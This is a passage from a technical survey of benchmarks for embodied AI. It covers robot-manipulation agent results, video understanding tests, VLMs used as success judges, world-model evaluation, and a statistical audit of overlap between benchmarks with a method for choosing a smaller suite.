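| Task | Human-written program | Opus 5 with GaP | Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool sorting | 47.1 / 33.7 | 26.7 / 13.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Tool hanging | 86.7 / 81.7 | 33.3 / 10.0 | 16.7 / 10.0 |
| Gear meshing | 100.0 / 90.0 | 70.0 / 60.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
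| Syringe packing | 87.0 / 63.0 | 33.3 / 12.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Cable insertion | 86.7 / 30.0 | 36.7 / 23.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Cable routing | 46.7 / 46.7 | 36.7 / 13.3 | 3.3 / 0.0 |

GaP did better than Claude Code in 11 of the 12 conditions and tied in the other. The same model averaged 2.5% with Claude Code and 30.7% with GaP. Some of the individual gaps are small for 30 instances, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the harness from that of the skill library, because Claude Code had neither. Human-written programs averaged 66.6% with the same skills and planning software, so the 36-point gap between them and GaP comes from how the model chose, configured and combined its software tools. This makes the comparison one of the cleaner measurements of that ability.

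Rows in the table aren't directly comparable because the tasks are scored differently. In sorting and hanging, every object counts as a separate attempt, so a robot that hangs four tools out of five gets 80%. In gear meshing, one misplaced gear fails the whole instance. VABAR also reports the time each program took, but only for successful attempts, which can make an unreliable system look faster than it is. On the easier cable-routing task, GaP's median time was 51 seconds, against 116 for the human-written program, but GaP succeeded less often and may have finished mainly the easy instances.

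The simulator affects the score even when the program is held fixed. Xie and colleagues ran the human-written programs in a second version of VABAR, built on NVIDIA's Isaac Lab-Arena, with different textures, lighting and object models. Success fell from 46.7% to 5.0% on the harder cable-routing task and from 87.0% to 52.5% on the easier syringe task, but rose from 86.7% to 97.5% on the easier cable-insertion task. These differences are as large as many of those between agents, so VABAR scores from the two versions should not be ranked together.

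The researchers also sorted the failures by cause and concluded that most came from movement planning and execution. These caused 96% of failures on the harder cable-insertion task, though perception errors were more common in cluttered sorting and syringe packing. This breakdown is a weak guide to the agent's errors because at least some of the figures seem to describe the human-written programs. It lists no failures for the easier gear task, in which GaP failed 30% of the time and the human-written program never failed.

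## Tests on robot video: understanding, judging and predicting it

Developers use footage from robots' cameras to test whether models can answer questions about a recording, tell whether the attempt it shows succeeded, or generate the video that a planned movement would produce. VSI-Bench also uses video, but its questions are about the layout of a room, not anyone's actions.

### Questions about what happened and what comes next

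For *RoboVQA*, Sermanet, Ding and colleagues (2023) collected 238 hours of video in three office buildings, where people and remotely operated robots carried out requests such as cleaning up a spill and putting a cup back. Crowd workers divided each recording into labelled steps of about 14 seconds. Because the order of the steps is known, software can write the questions. For example, once the spill is gone, the right answer to "what should happen next?" is the label of the following step.

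Models answer in their own words. Software checks each answer against a database of answers that humans have already rated, and a human rater marks only the new ones. Rating is slow, so the researchers limited the test to about 1,000 questions from 50 recordings, or about 20 per recording. A model that misunderstands one recording can therefore lose about two percentage points.

Some later papers don't use raters. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) scores RoboVQA with BLEU-1, which is roughly the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer. If the reference is "place the apple in the bowl", the wrong answer "remove the apple from the bowl" scores 67% because four of its six words match, while the acceptable answer "put the fruit in its dish" scores 33%. GPT-4V's score of 32.2 therefore doesn't show how often it was right. Before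 comparing published RoboVQA results, developers should check which scoring method each one used.

Sermanet and colleagues also measured planning by the share of steps at which a person had to correct the model. Over 854 steps in recorded videos, their small model, trained on RoboVQA, needed correction 44.0% of the time, and Google's larger PaLM-E, without that training, 81.4% of the time. The task continues after each correction, so the model is also tested on the later steps, whereas a chain in CALVIN ends at the first failure.

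*EgoPlan-Bench2* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests only whether a model can choose the next action in a task. Its videos show people at work and at home, filmed from their own viewpoint. The model gets video of the task so far, the current scene and a goal, then picks one of four actions. The wrong options come from other moments of the same task, so recognising that someone is doing laundry, for example, isn't enough to pick the right one.

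The researchers tried to remove questions that a model could answer without following the video. They rejected a final frame if an older open model, InternVL-1.5, could predict the next action from it alone, and they removed questions that GPT-4 could answer from the text. Annotators then had to agree with the recorded answer. The best model in 2024, GPT-4V, scored 32.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. A stronger model may find clues in a final frame that InternVL-1.5 missed, so developers should repeat the final-frame check with a current model before treating a high score as evidence of planning.

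*Cosmos-Reason1* (Azzolini, Bai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cosmos reasoning set, which combines questions about several robots and human demonstrations. Its five parts, of roughly 100 questions each, differ greatly in difficulty, which an overall score hides. In tests by Dissanayake and colleagues, nine models scored between 63% and 85% on the RoboVQA part, which uses true-or-false questions. On the part based on BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of a small arm, they scored between 27% and 37%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing if the questions have four real options.

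FoMER, the benchmark that Dissanayake and colleagues built, reuses the Cosmos questions, so a suite that lists both counts them twice.

ERQA is often reported alongside these tests, but it uses still images. A photograph of a gripper around a mug on a table doesn't show whether the robot is picking the mug up or has just put it down, but a video usually does. Still images are enough for questions about where to grasp or which object is closer, so ERQA is a reasonable test of those abilities, though a weak test of whether a model can follow events. *Robo2VLM* (2025) falls between still-image and video tests because some of its multiple-choice questions show several images from different stages of one movement.

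| Test | Questions | What the model sees | How answers are scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboVQA | About 1,000 | Robot and human video | Own words, marked by people |
| EgoPlan-Bench2 | 1,321 | Human video, up to five minutes | Four options |
| Cosmos reasoning set | 510 | Robot and human video | Multiple choice, true or false |
| FoMER | 1,112 | Video and still images | Mixed formats, marked by GPT-4o |
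| ERQA | 400 | Still images | Multiple choice |
| Robot-R1 Bench | 215 | 50 simulated still images | Own words, marked by GPT-4o from 0 to 3 |

### Language models as markers

Using a language model to mark free-text answers is cheaper than using people, but its reliability depends on the question. *Robot-R1* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o's marks on Robot-R1 Bench with those of eight people with robotics expertise, who marked 80 answers without knowing which model had written them. The correlation was about 0.9 for questions on spatial relations, movements and the next high-level action, but only 0.33 for planning. The researchers suggest this is because plans are long and several different ones can be correct.

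Training with the paper's method seemed to lower the model's planning score from 1.66 to 1.44, but a second training run with a different random seed reached 1.70. Neither score is very informative because the marker often disagrees with experts.

FoMER uses GPT-4o to score both the final answer and the written reasoning, which it rates on ten criteria such as safety and physical causality, regardless of whether the final answer is right. To check GPT-4o's marking, three volunteers answered 50 questions and also marked answers themselves. The volunteers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.0% and their own answers 84.5%, while GPT-4o gave them 60.0% and 80.9%. GPT-4o was a little stricter, but the volunteers led Gemini by about 20 points with either marker. This supports using GPT-4o to compare systems that are far apart, but doesn't show that it can separate close ones. When Qwen3-32B replaced GPT-4o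 as the marker, Gemini's lead over OpenAI's o4-mini on final answers fell from 2.4 points to 0.8.

Another problem with the reasoning score is that it probably favors Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the nine models tested, because that model drafted the reference reasoning, which people then edited. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was the only open model that kept up with some of the closed ones.

### Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

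A simulator can check whether a drawer is open, but with a real robot someone has to watch to see whether the task succeeded. Many developers now give a VLM the recording and the instruction, and use its judgment to score policies, select training data or decide whether the robot should try again.

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested how often such verdicts are right. They collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots, and kept the original success or failure labels. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, such as when an arm missed its grasp, and the others were staged or made by editing recordings of successes.

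They scored 13 VLMs by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of successes recognised + share of failures recognised) / 2

A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0.50, no matter how many failures the test contains. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. The table shows six of the models and three of the sources.

| Judge | Average of 13 sources | Staged mistakes (RoboFAC) | Mixed tasks under human control (RH20T) | Assembly (REASSEMBLE) |
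|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Guardian (trained to detect failures) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| RoboFAC-7B (trained to detect failures) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The general-purpose models do well on staged mistakes but score close to chance on assembly, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole. The models tested don't include the strongest of late 2026, which may do better. But the researchers left out attempts that several sources had labelled partly successful or ambiguous, so ordinary recordings are probably harder to judge than the ones in the test.

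An error rate like this shrinks the differences between policies. If a judge recognises a share s of successes and a share f of failures, a policy with true success rate p appears to have a success rate of

p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

If a judge recognises a share s of successes and f of failures, the apparent gap between two policies' success rates is the true gap multiplied by (s + f − 1), or twice the balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the multiplier is 0.54. For example, if the judge recognises 87% of successes and 67% of failures, policies with true success rates of 20% and 60% will appear to succeed 44% and 65% of the time. The gap shrinks from 40 points to about 22. At 0.60, the best score on assembly, a 40-point gap would shrink to eight. The calculation assumes that s and f are the same for both policies. If one policy fails in ways that are harder to see,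 the judge could rank the worse policy higher.

Published scores for specialised judges can be misleading. RoboFAC-7B had a reported accuracy of 80.6% on its own test, but about 80% of the recordings in that test are failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same data, it labelled 58 of 60 recordings as failures, including 28 of the 30 successes. All five specialised detectors also did worse than the general models they were built from. Guardian came closest, at 0.627 against 0.629, but only because it did well on two data sources from its own developers. Without those sources, it scored 0.596 and its base model scored 0.639.

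Most of the errors that Navasardyan and colleagues inspected by hand went the other way, with failed attempts judged successful. Gemma-4-31B's written reasoning often raised a doubt and then dismissed it. After a failed attempt to stack objects, the model wrote "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model reported seeing the apple in the bowl. Its reasoning was longer for wrong verdicts than for right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464, so allowing more reasoning is unlikely to fix the problem. The inspection covered only a small share of errors and followed no fixed protocol, so it suggests a cause but doesn't measure how common it is.

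Zooming in helps a little. When Gemini first chose the part of the image it needed to judge the outcome and then used a crop of that part, balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

### The same recording under different instructions

A judge also has to give the same verdict when someone rewords the instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests this for VLMs that supply rewards, the scores for how well a robot is doing in training. RoboRMBench has 2,390 recordings of real robots, each labelled with how much of the task the robot completed, and 21,673 checked rewordings of the instructions, about nine per recording.

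There are three types of rewording. Lexical changes replace words, so "put the cup on the plate" might become "place the mug on the dish". Syntactic changes alter the sentence structure. Action-goal changes might replace the same instruction with "the cup should be on the plate". The movement in the video stays the same, so a sound judge should give it the same progress score each time.

Both closed and open VLMs often changed their scores substantially when the wording changed, and sometimes rewording alone changed the verdict from failure to success. Scores became less stable as the wording moved further from the original, and larger models and explicit reasoning didn't reliably reduce this instability. Two laboratories could therefore judge the same recordings with the same VLM and report different success rates because one wrote "mug" and the other wrote "cup".

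Models trained to give rewards from robot recordings were much more stable. But a stable judge can still be inaccurate. If a judge calls nearly everything a failure, as RoboFAC-7B does, its verdicts would barely change when the instructions are reworded. A developer who plans to use a VLM as a judge should therefore compare its verdicts with human labels on recordings from their own robot, then repeat the test with reworded instructions to check stability.

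### Predicting what the robot's actions will cause

A world model predicts how a scene will change, often as video. If it is good enough, a robot could compare the likely results of several movements before choosing one. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) surveys 160 benchmarks to find out whether existing tests can show that such predictions help. It finds that 113 score a system's success at carrying out tasks, 43 score predictions or answers without any action, and only four turn a prediction into action and score the result.

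Visual-quality scores are the most common way to assess generated video. VBench divides quality into 16 dimensions, and EWMBench, which is aimed at world models for robots, scores the scene, the motion and how well the video matches the described task. Another common measure, Fréchet video distance, compares the statistics of a set of generated clips with those of real ones. A video in which the gripper closes beside the cup instead of on it could still do well on this measure, because it looks like real robot footage. Some tests focus on physical plausibility. VideoPhy, for example, uses human ratings of whether generated events obey everyday physics, but a video can obey physics and still show the wrong event.

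Action-consistency tests check whether a generated video follows the robot's commands. If the command moves the gripper five centimetres to the left, the gripper in the video should move the same distance in that direction. WorldSimBench scores video models on how their output looks and on whether it leads to consistent actions. RoboWM-Bench tests whether a robot could carry out the predicted movement. This can expose videos that look convincing but contain an impossible grasp or an arm that passes through the table.

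World-in-World and WorldArena go further and score task success when a system uses the world model to act. This doesn't isolate the value of prediction, since the success might come from the part of the system that chooses actions. Isolating it requires a comparison with a matched policy that attempts the same tasks without the predictions. Jena and colleagues find that none of the four benchmarks runs that comparison separately for each ability. They answer the question in their title with "we cannot yet tell", and they report no correlation between video quality and policy success.

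The evidence may be even thinner than the survey's count suggests. The survey lists 11 benchmarks that explicitly compare world models with VLAs, but six of the seven it names as examples date from 2019 to 2022, before the first models called VLAs appeared in 2023. CoPhy (2019), for instance, tests reasoning about what would have happened under changed physical conditions. Such tests may compare models with and without prediction, but they don't compare a VLA with a world-model policy, which is how the survey defines a contrast. Rankings of world-action models against VLAs are also inconclusive, because the systems differ in size and training data too.

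Some developers use world models as simulators instead. The policy acts inside the generated video, and a VLM judges whether it succeeded. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, one such project, WorldGym, found that GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on recordings of the RT-1 policy and then used it to judge generated rollouts. On FailBench's simulated rollouts of RT-1 and a related policy, GPT-4o scored 0.63. Errors in the video or by the judge can affect the final success rate, and the rate alone doesn't show which of them caused a change.

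### Frames, human hands and long clips

Most VLMs receive a selection of frames, so the number of frames is part of the test. FoMER gives every model eight frames from clips that mostly last one to ten seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.0% with eight frames, 51.9% with only the middle frame and 69.6% with the whole video. Guessing on some questions contributed to the single-frame score. A common frame limit treats models equally, but it understates what a model with good video input can do.

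FailBench gives the whole video to models that accept it and 32 evenly spaced frames to the others. Its score therefore measures the model together with its input method, which is closer to how a developer would use the model. EgoPlan-Bench2 scores combine the two even more, because the number of frames ranged from 6 to 100 depending on the model. The model given 100 frames scored 23.8%, which is below chance, so extra frames don't make up for a weak model.

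Evenly spaced frames can miss short events. For clips of three to five minutes, FoMER uses 32 frames, or one every six to nine seconds. If an object slips for half a second, the chance that a frame shows the slip is less than one in ten. The object may be visible on the floor later, but a button press can leave no trace. In one EgoPlan-Bench2 example, a person briefly switched on a machine between two sampled frames, and GPT-4V chose the action the person had already completed.

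Whether one frame is enough depends on the task. Two of FailBench's sources supply only the first and last moments of each attempt, and the best models still reached about 0.85 on them, probably because an object's final position often shows whether the robot put it in the right place. To judge the order of steps, or whether the robot pressed a button, a model needs to see the moments in between. Developers can test this by running their chosen benchmark with one frame and with many. If the score barely changes, the benchmark measures little about video understanding.

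Human video takes less time to collect than robot video. In RoboVQA, people produced 55% of the episodes but only 22% of the hours. Human video is also useful for training. With the total fixed at 500,000 question-and-answer pairs, a model trained on half human and half robot data had an error rate of 62.4% on robot test videos, compared with 62.7% for one trained on robot data alone.

Human video is a weaker substitute for robot video when used as a test. On the human part of the Cosmos set, the nine models in the FoMER comparison averaged 46%, while on the AgiBot and BridgeData V2 robot parts they averaged 41% and 32%. Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 14 points on the human videos but tied for sixth on BridgeData V2. The parts also have different questions, and only about 100 each, so these results don't prove that human hands are easier to follow than grippers. They do show that a high EgoPlan-Bench2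 score, which comes entirely from human video, can't replace a result on the robot a developer plans to use.

Longer clips raise the cost quickly. A five-minute video sampled once a second produces 300 images, compared with eight under the usual EgoPlan-Bench2 setting. Judging 2,100 rollouts with 32 frames each takes 67,200 images from one camera and three times as many from three. Developers can save money by lowering the resolution, but in assembly tasks the detail that shows whether the robot succeeded may occupy only a few dozen pixels. For those tasks, a cropped close-up of the final seconds is probably a better use of the same budget than more frames of the whole table.

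## Measuring overlap and cutting a suite down

Many tests of grounding, spatial reasoning and video contain similar questions. If two tests rank models in the same order, a developer learns little more from running both than from running one, and an average that includes both counts one ability twice. In August 2026, Navasardyan and Davtyan measured this overlap for twelve question-answering tests and used the results to choose a suite of four.

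### The matrix of models and tests

The audit started from 51 benchmarks and applied three filters. Each benchmark needed published scores for at least five candidate models and had to recur in recent model reports, and the final set had to cover the main kinds of task. Twelve benchmarks remained, ten of which appear in earlier sections. The other two are RealWorldQA, xAI's set of 765 questions about everyday scenes, and BLINK, a test of visual perception that often uses several images. The first filter excludes tests that few developers report, so the audit can't show whether a newer or less popular test adds anything.

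Navasardyan and Davtyan then kept the 51 models that had scores on at least eight of the twelve tests, giving a grid of 612 cells. Published sources filled 405 cells, including 25 where the sources disagreed and the researchers took the median. Their own runs filled another 159, and 48 stayed empty. They checked their set-up against some published results but did not verify the published scores.

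Of the 51 models in the audit, 30 are InternVL models, Qwen models or fine-tuned versions of Qwen models. Related models tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses, so the audit's margins of error are probably too narrow.

### How similarly two tests rank models

The basic measure is again Spearman's rank correlation. It ignores the size of the gaps between models, which suits the audit because the tests differ so much in difficulty, with average scores from 30 on RefSpatial-Bench to 82 on CV-Bench. The formula is

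ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. The table works through it for nine models that Huang and colleagues scored on two pointing tests.

| Model | Where2Place | Rank | RefSpatial-Bench | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied-R1 | 69.5 | 1 | 39.7 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.7 | 2 | 43.0 | 2 | 0 |
| MiMo-Embodied | 63.6 | 3.5 | 48.0 | 1 | 6.25 |
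| RoboBrain 2.0 | 63.6 | 3.5 | 32.5 | 6 | 6.25 |
| Pelican-VL | 57.8 | 5 | 37.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 6 | 36.5 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 39.7 | 7 | 21.6 | 7 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34.8 | 8 | 16.8 | 8 | 0 |
| VeBrain | 12.3 | 9 | 0.3 | 9 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 18.5, so ρ = 1 − 111/720 = 0.85. The three weakest models rank in the same order on both tests, and most of the disagreement is near the top.

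In the audit, the same two tests have a correlation of 0.860 across 50 models, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.93. CV-Bench and EmbSpatial-Bench have a higher correlation, at 0.876. Only these two of the 66 pairs are above 0.8, and Navasardyan and Davtyan treat both pairs as near-duplicates. The next highest correlations are 0.758 for ERQA and RealWorldQA, and 0.748 for RealWorldQA and OmniSpatial. The average over all pairs is 0.487. No pair has a negative correlation, but VSI-Bench and BLINK are effectively unrelated, at 0.002.

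### Predicting a test from the other eleven

A test can also overlap with several others at once without closely matching any of them. To check for this, Navasardyan and Davtyan left out one model, fitted a formula that predicted its score on one test from its scores on the other eleven, and compared the prediction with the real score. They repeated this for every model and every test. The formula was a ridge regression, which keeps the weights on the eleven predictors small so that it fits less of the noise. They summarized the errors as

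R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average score)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the formula did no better than guessing the average every time.

| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation | R² from the other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where2Place | 100 | 42.3 | 19.8 | 0.727 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 200 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 0.721 |
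| ERQA | 400 | 44.5 | 8.5 | 0.706 |
| CV-Bench | 2,638 | 81.7 | 6.1 | 0.614 |
| MindCube | 21,154 | 42.2 | 11.7 | 0.599 |
| SAT | 150 | 68.6 | 11.7 | 0.468 |
| EmbSpatial-Bench | 3,640 | 73.2 | 8.0 | 0.463 |
| OmniSpatial | 1,533 | 46.4 | 6.1 | 0.453 |
| VSI-Bench | 5,130 | 46.9 | 12.8 | 0.421 |
| BLINK | 3,807 | 65.4 | 12.3 | 0.378 |
| RoboSpatial | 350 | 50.5 | 9.5 | 0.351 |
| RealWorldQA | 765 | 68.0 | 9.0 | 0.319 |

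MindCube is among the three strongest predictors for seven of the other eleven tests, more than any other benchmark. ERQA and RefSpatial-Bench are next, with five each.

A high R² does not mean a developer can skip the test and estimate the score. Where2Place has the highest R², but its typical prediction error is about 10 points because its scores vary so much. The typical error is about 7 points on RealWorldQA, which has the lowest R².

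The two measures of overlap also sometimes disagree. EmbSpatial-Bench ranks models almost exactly as CV-Bench does, yet its R² is only 0.463. Unlike a rank correlation, R² depends on the scores themselves, so a few extreme models can dominate it. The lowest EmbSpatial-Bench score is 43.2, about 30 points below the average, and that one model accounts for more than a quarter of the variance in those scores. A large error on that model's score would lower R² a lot, even if the formula predicted every other model well.

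### How double counting moves a ranking

A plain average of the twelve tests counts pointing twice because two tests measure it. Navasardyan and Davtyan ranked the models by this average, then replaced each near-duplicate pair of tests with the mean of its two scores, leaving ten columns. When they ranked the models again, 22 of the 51 moved by at least three places. MiMo-Embodied fell nine places and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight, while GPT-4o rose nine and Claude Sonnet 4 rose eight. The models that fell had benefited from the double weight on pointing.

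Merging any two pairs of columns changes the weights and therefore some ranks, so overlap doesn't explain all of this movement. Merging two unrelated pairs would have shown how much the ranks move without overlap, but the audit reports no such control. It presents the merged ranking only as a demonstration, not as the correct ranking.

Language-model tests have the same problem. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined a Hugging Face leaderboard that averages six of them. Scores on two of the six correlated at 0.96 across 4,576 models. Giving the six tests random weights changed the top model 38% of the time.

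### The general-ability component

Since every correlation is zero or higher, a common factor may influence all twelve scores. Navasardyan and Davtyan looked for one with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. After they put every test on the same scale, the first component captured 55.2% of the variance. All twelve tests contribute to it in the same direction, with loadings from 0.48 for RealWorldQA to 0.88 for CV-Bench.

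That figure is largely another way of expressing the average correlation. If all 66 pairs correlated at exactly 0.487, the first component would hold (1 + 11 × 0.487) / 12, or 53%. Sha and Zhao's measure, called effective dimensionality, turns such shares into a rough count of independent signals:

ED = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is one component's share of the variance. ED is 1 if a single component explains all the variance and 12 if twelve components explain equal parts. The first share is 0.552, so ED must be between 2.0 and 3.1 however the rest is divided. By this measure, the twelve tests are equivalent to about two or three unrelated ones.

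A suite average on these tests mostly ranks models by general ability rather than by skill in the physical world. Navasardyan and Davtyan collected the same models' scores on nine general measures, including document reading, science questions and human preference votes, none of which tests spatial skill. The component shared by the physical tests, calculated without these scores, correlated at 0.952 with the main component of the nine general measures. It correlated at 0.871 with MMLU-Pro, which contains no images, though only 16 models had scores for that comparison.

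This component probably looks larger because the audit covers such a wide range of models, from ones with 1 billion parameters to GPT-5, and nearly any test separates those. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, compared the 50 strongest and 50 weakest models on a general image test and found much more overlap between skills among the weak ones. Sha and Zhao found a pair of language tests whose correlation was about +0.5 over all 4,576 models and −0.64 within a selected group of 188.

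Even so, the physical tests seem to depend less on one component than general language-model tests do. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) found that the first component explained 78% to 90% of the variance in blocks of public scores with no missing entries. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports 73.7% for eight models on 54 agent benchmarks, all run through one software harness. Some of these blocks have only six to eleven models, which tends to raise the share.

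### What remains without general ability

Navasardyan and Davtyan next removed the general component. For each test, they predicted every model's score from its general ability and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The average correlation between tests, ignoring sign, fell from 0.487 to 0.250, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to six. With around 50 models, unrelated tests would average about 0.11 by chance, so some shared skill remains.

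Both near-duplicate pairs kept most of their agreement, which fell from 0.860 to 0.801 for Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench and from 0.876 to 0.784 for CV-Bench and EmbSpatial-Bench. Agreement between ERQA and MindCube fell only from 0.656 to 0.613, which is harder to explain because ERQA tests what a robot should do and MindCube tests where hidden objects are. ERQA and EmbSpatial-Bench fell from 0.729 to 0.197, so their agreement mostly reflected general ability.

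VSI-Bench and BLINK scores are uncorrelated overall, but among equally capable models the correlation is −0.363, so models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. Training on VSI-style questions may be the cause.

These leftover correlations are less certain than the raw ones because the researchers had to fill in some missing values. Only 32 of the 51 models had scores on at least four of the nine general measures. When the researchers used only those 32 models, the two near-duplicate pairs still had strong correlations, at 0.77 and 0.84.

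### Choosing tests one at a time

To build a smaller suite, Navasardyan and Davtyan looked for tests that spread models widely and that the tests already chosen could not predict. They combined the two requirements in one rule:

U(b | S) = g(b) × (1 − R²(b ~ S))

S is the set of tests already chosen and b is a candidate. R²(b ~ S) is the share of the candidate's variance that the chosen tests explain in an ordinary regression. The other factor, g, is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

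g = (average gap between two models' scores) / (2 × average score)

The average gap is taken over all ordered pairs of models, including each model with itself. Four models that score 20, 30, 40 and 50 have an average gap of 12.5 and an average score of 35, so g = 12.5 / (2 × 35) = 0.18.

The selection is greedy, which means that each step adds the test with the highest U and never reconsiders earlier choices. The first five steps were:

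| Step | Test added | g | 1 − R² | U | Share of total U so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RefSpatial-Bench | 0.343 | 1.000 | 0.343 | 38.8% |
| 2 | MindCube | 0.153 | 0.913 | 0.140 | 54.6% |
| 3 | VSI-Bench | 0.153 | 0.746 | 0.114 | 67.5% |
| 4 | BLINK | 0.106 | 0.913 | 0.097 | 78.5% |
| 5 | Where2Place | 0.265 | 0.217 | 0.058 | 85.0% |

At step 1 there is nothing to overlap with, so the test with the highest Gini coefficient, RefSpatial-Bench, is chosen. Where2Place has the second highest, 0.265, but RefSpatial-Bench can predict most of its results. Where2Place would have needed an R² below 0.47 to be chosen over MindCube at step 2, and its rank correlation of 0.86 with RefSpatial-Bench suggests a value nearer 0.74. By step 5, the four chosen tests explain 78.3% of the variance in Where2Place, so its U is 0.265 × 0.217 = 0.058. VSI-Bench and BLINK have much lower Gini coefficients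 but higher values of U because they overlap less with the chosen tests.

The audit recommends stopping after the first four tests, which account for 78.5% of the summed U values. The last four add only 4.4%. The 78.5% doesn't mean that the first four tests reproduce that share of the information in the other eight, or that they rank the models in nearly the same order as all twelve.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested more directly whether a few benchmarks are enough, by hiding known scores and predicting them. They chose five benchmarks from a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and used them to predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. For models newer than the data behind the predictions, the error with five known scores was 4.83 points. These errors are small enough to place a model roughly, but they are often larger than the gaps between leading models.

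### The Gini coefficient favors hard tests

The Gini coefficient divides by the average score, so a hard test gets a higher value than an easy one with the same gaps between models. If the four models above scored 60, 70, 80 and 90 instead, the gaps would stay the same but g would drop from 0.18 to 0.08. In the audit's data, SAT and MindCube also have the same spread, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, but g is 0.097 for SAT and 0.153 for MindCube.

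The result also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables* (Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky, 2025) shows that many common inequality measures can rank countries differently depending on whether they are applied to the share of children who are vaccinated or the share who are not. The same problem arises with test scores, which run from 0 to 100, because every success rate implies a failure rate.

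Recalculating the audit's coefficients from failure rates instead of accuracy changes the order substantially, because the gaps stay the same but the divisor becomes the average error. SAT would come first at 0.21, followed by BLINK at 0.20, Where2Place at 0.19 and CV-Bench at 0.17. RefSpatial-Bench, the audit's first pick, would fall to the middle of the list at 0.15.

Navasardyan and Davtyan count successes because they want to penalize tests that most models already pass, and counting failures would move CV-Bench up to fourth place. But their formula also favors tests that nearly every model fails. If four models scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 100, g would be 0.25, higher than for the models that scored 20 to 50.

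Standard deviation avoids both effects, and by that measure Where2Place would be the first pick, at 19.8 to RefSpatial-Bench's 18.1. The audit doesn't vary its measure of spread, but it does force other tests to go first. If Where2Place goes first, the next three are MindCube, VSI-Bench and RefSpatial-Bench, and BLINK drops out. The suite then contains both pointing tests, although the rule is meant to avoid near-duplicates. The rule still picks RefSpatial-Bench, even though the first three tests explain 75% of its variance, because its Gini coefficient is so high.

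### Low predictability can be noise

The rule counts any variation the other tests can't predict as new information, including noise. A fake benchmark that gave each model a random score between 0 and 100 would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.33. RefSpatial-Bench would explain almost none of the variation in its scores, so the rule would choose it second, ahead of MindCube.

One source of noise in real tests is their limited number of questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of vision-language models, found that repeat runs with different random seeds varied by less than half a point, and it identifies the choice of questions as the main source of uncertainty. But question sampling adds too little noise to explain the results for the audit's least predictable tests. RealWorldQA has 765 questions and an average score of 68%, so its standard error is about 1.7 points, against a standard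 deviation of 9.0 points between models. Sampling therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variance, while the other eleven tests leave 68% unexplained. Sampling accounts for less than 1% of the variance for BLINK and about 10% for SAT, which has only 150 questions.

Differences in how laboratories run the tests are a more likely cause. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* ran eight spatial tests with both the official prompts and one standard prompt, and the gap in scores varied by test and by model family. The audit's published scores come from many laboratories, whose results for the same model and test can differ by several points, as they do for RynnBrain 1.1 on VSI-Bench. Errors like these make tests look more distinct than they are. A correction dating from 1904 divides the correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities.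 Correcting only for question sampling would raise the pointing pair's correlation from 0.86 to about 0.90. A full correction would need reliability figures across prompts and seeds, and *Measured or Real?* (2026) finds that researchers usually assume reliability across seeds instead of measuring it.

A test can also have low agreement with others because it covers different subjects. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared four mathematics tests and found that MathVista, which uses images, agreed least with the others. Between 30% and 40% of its questions were on other subjects, such as reading charts, and its agreement rose when the researchers removed general image questions. BLINK may be a similar case, since it is the most general of the twelve tests and its low agreement with the others counts in its favor in the audit.

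Shortcuts have the same effect. When models can score well on VSI-Bench by learning its common answers, scores on tests without that flaw don't easily predict the VSI-Bench ranking, so the flaw makes VSI-Bench look more valuable under the rule.

### Too few models for the later steps

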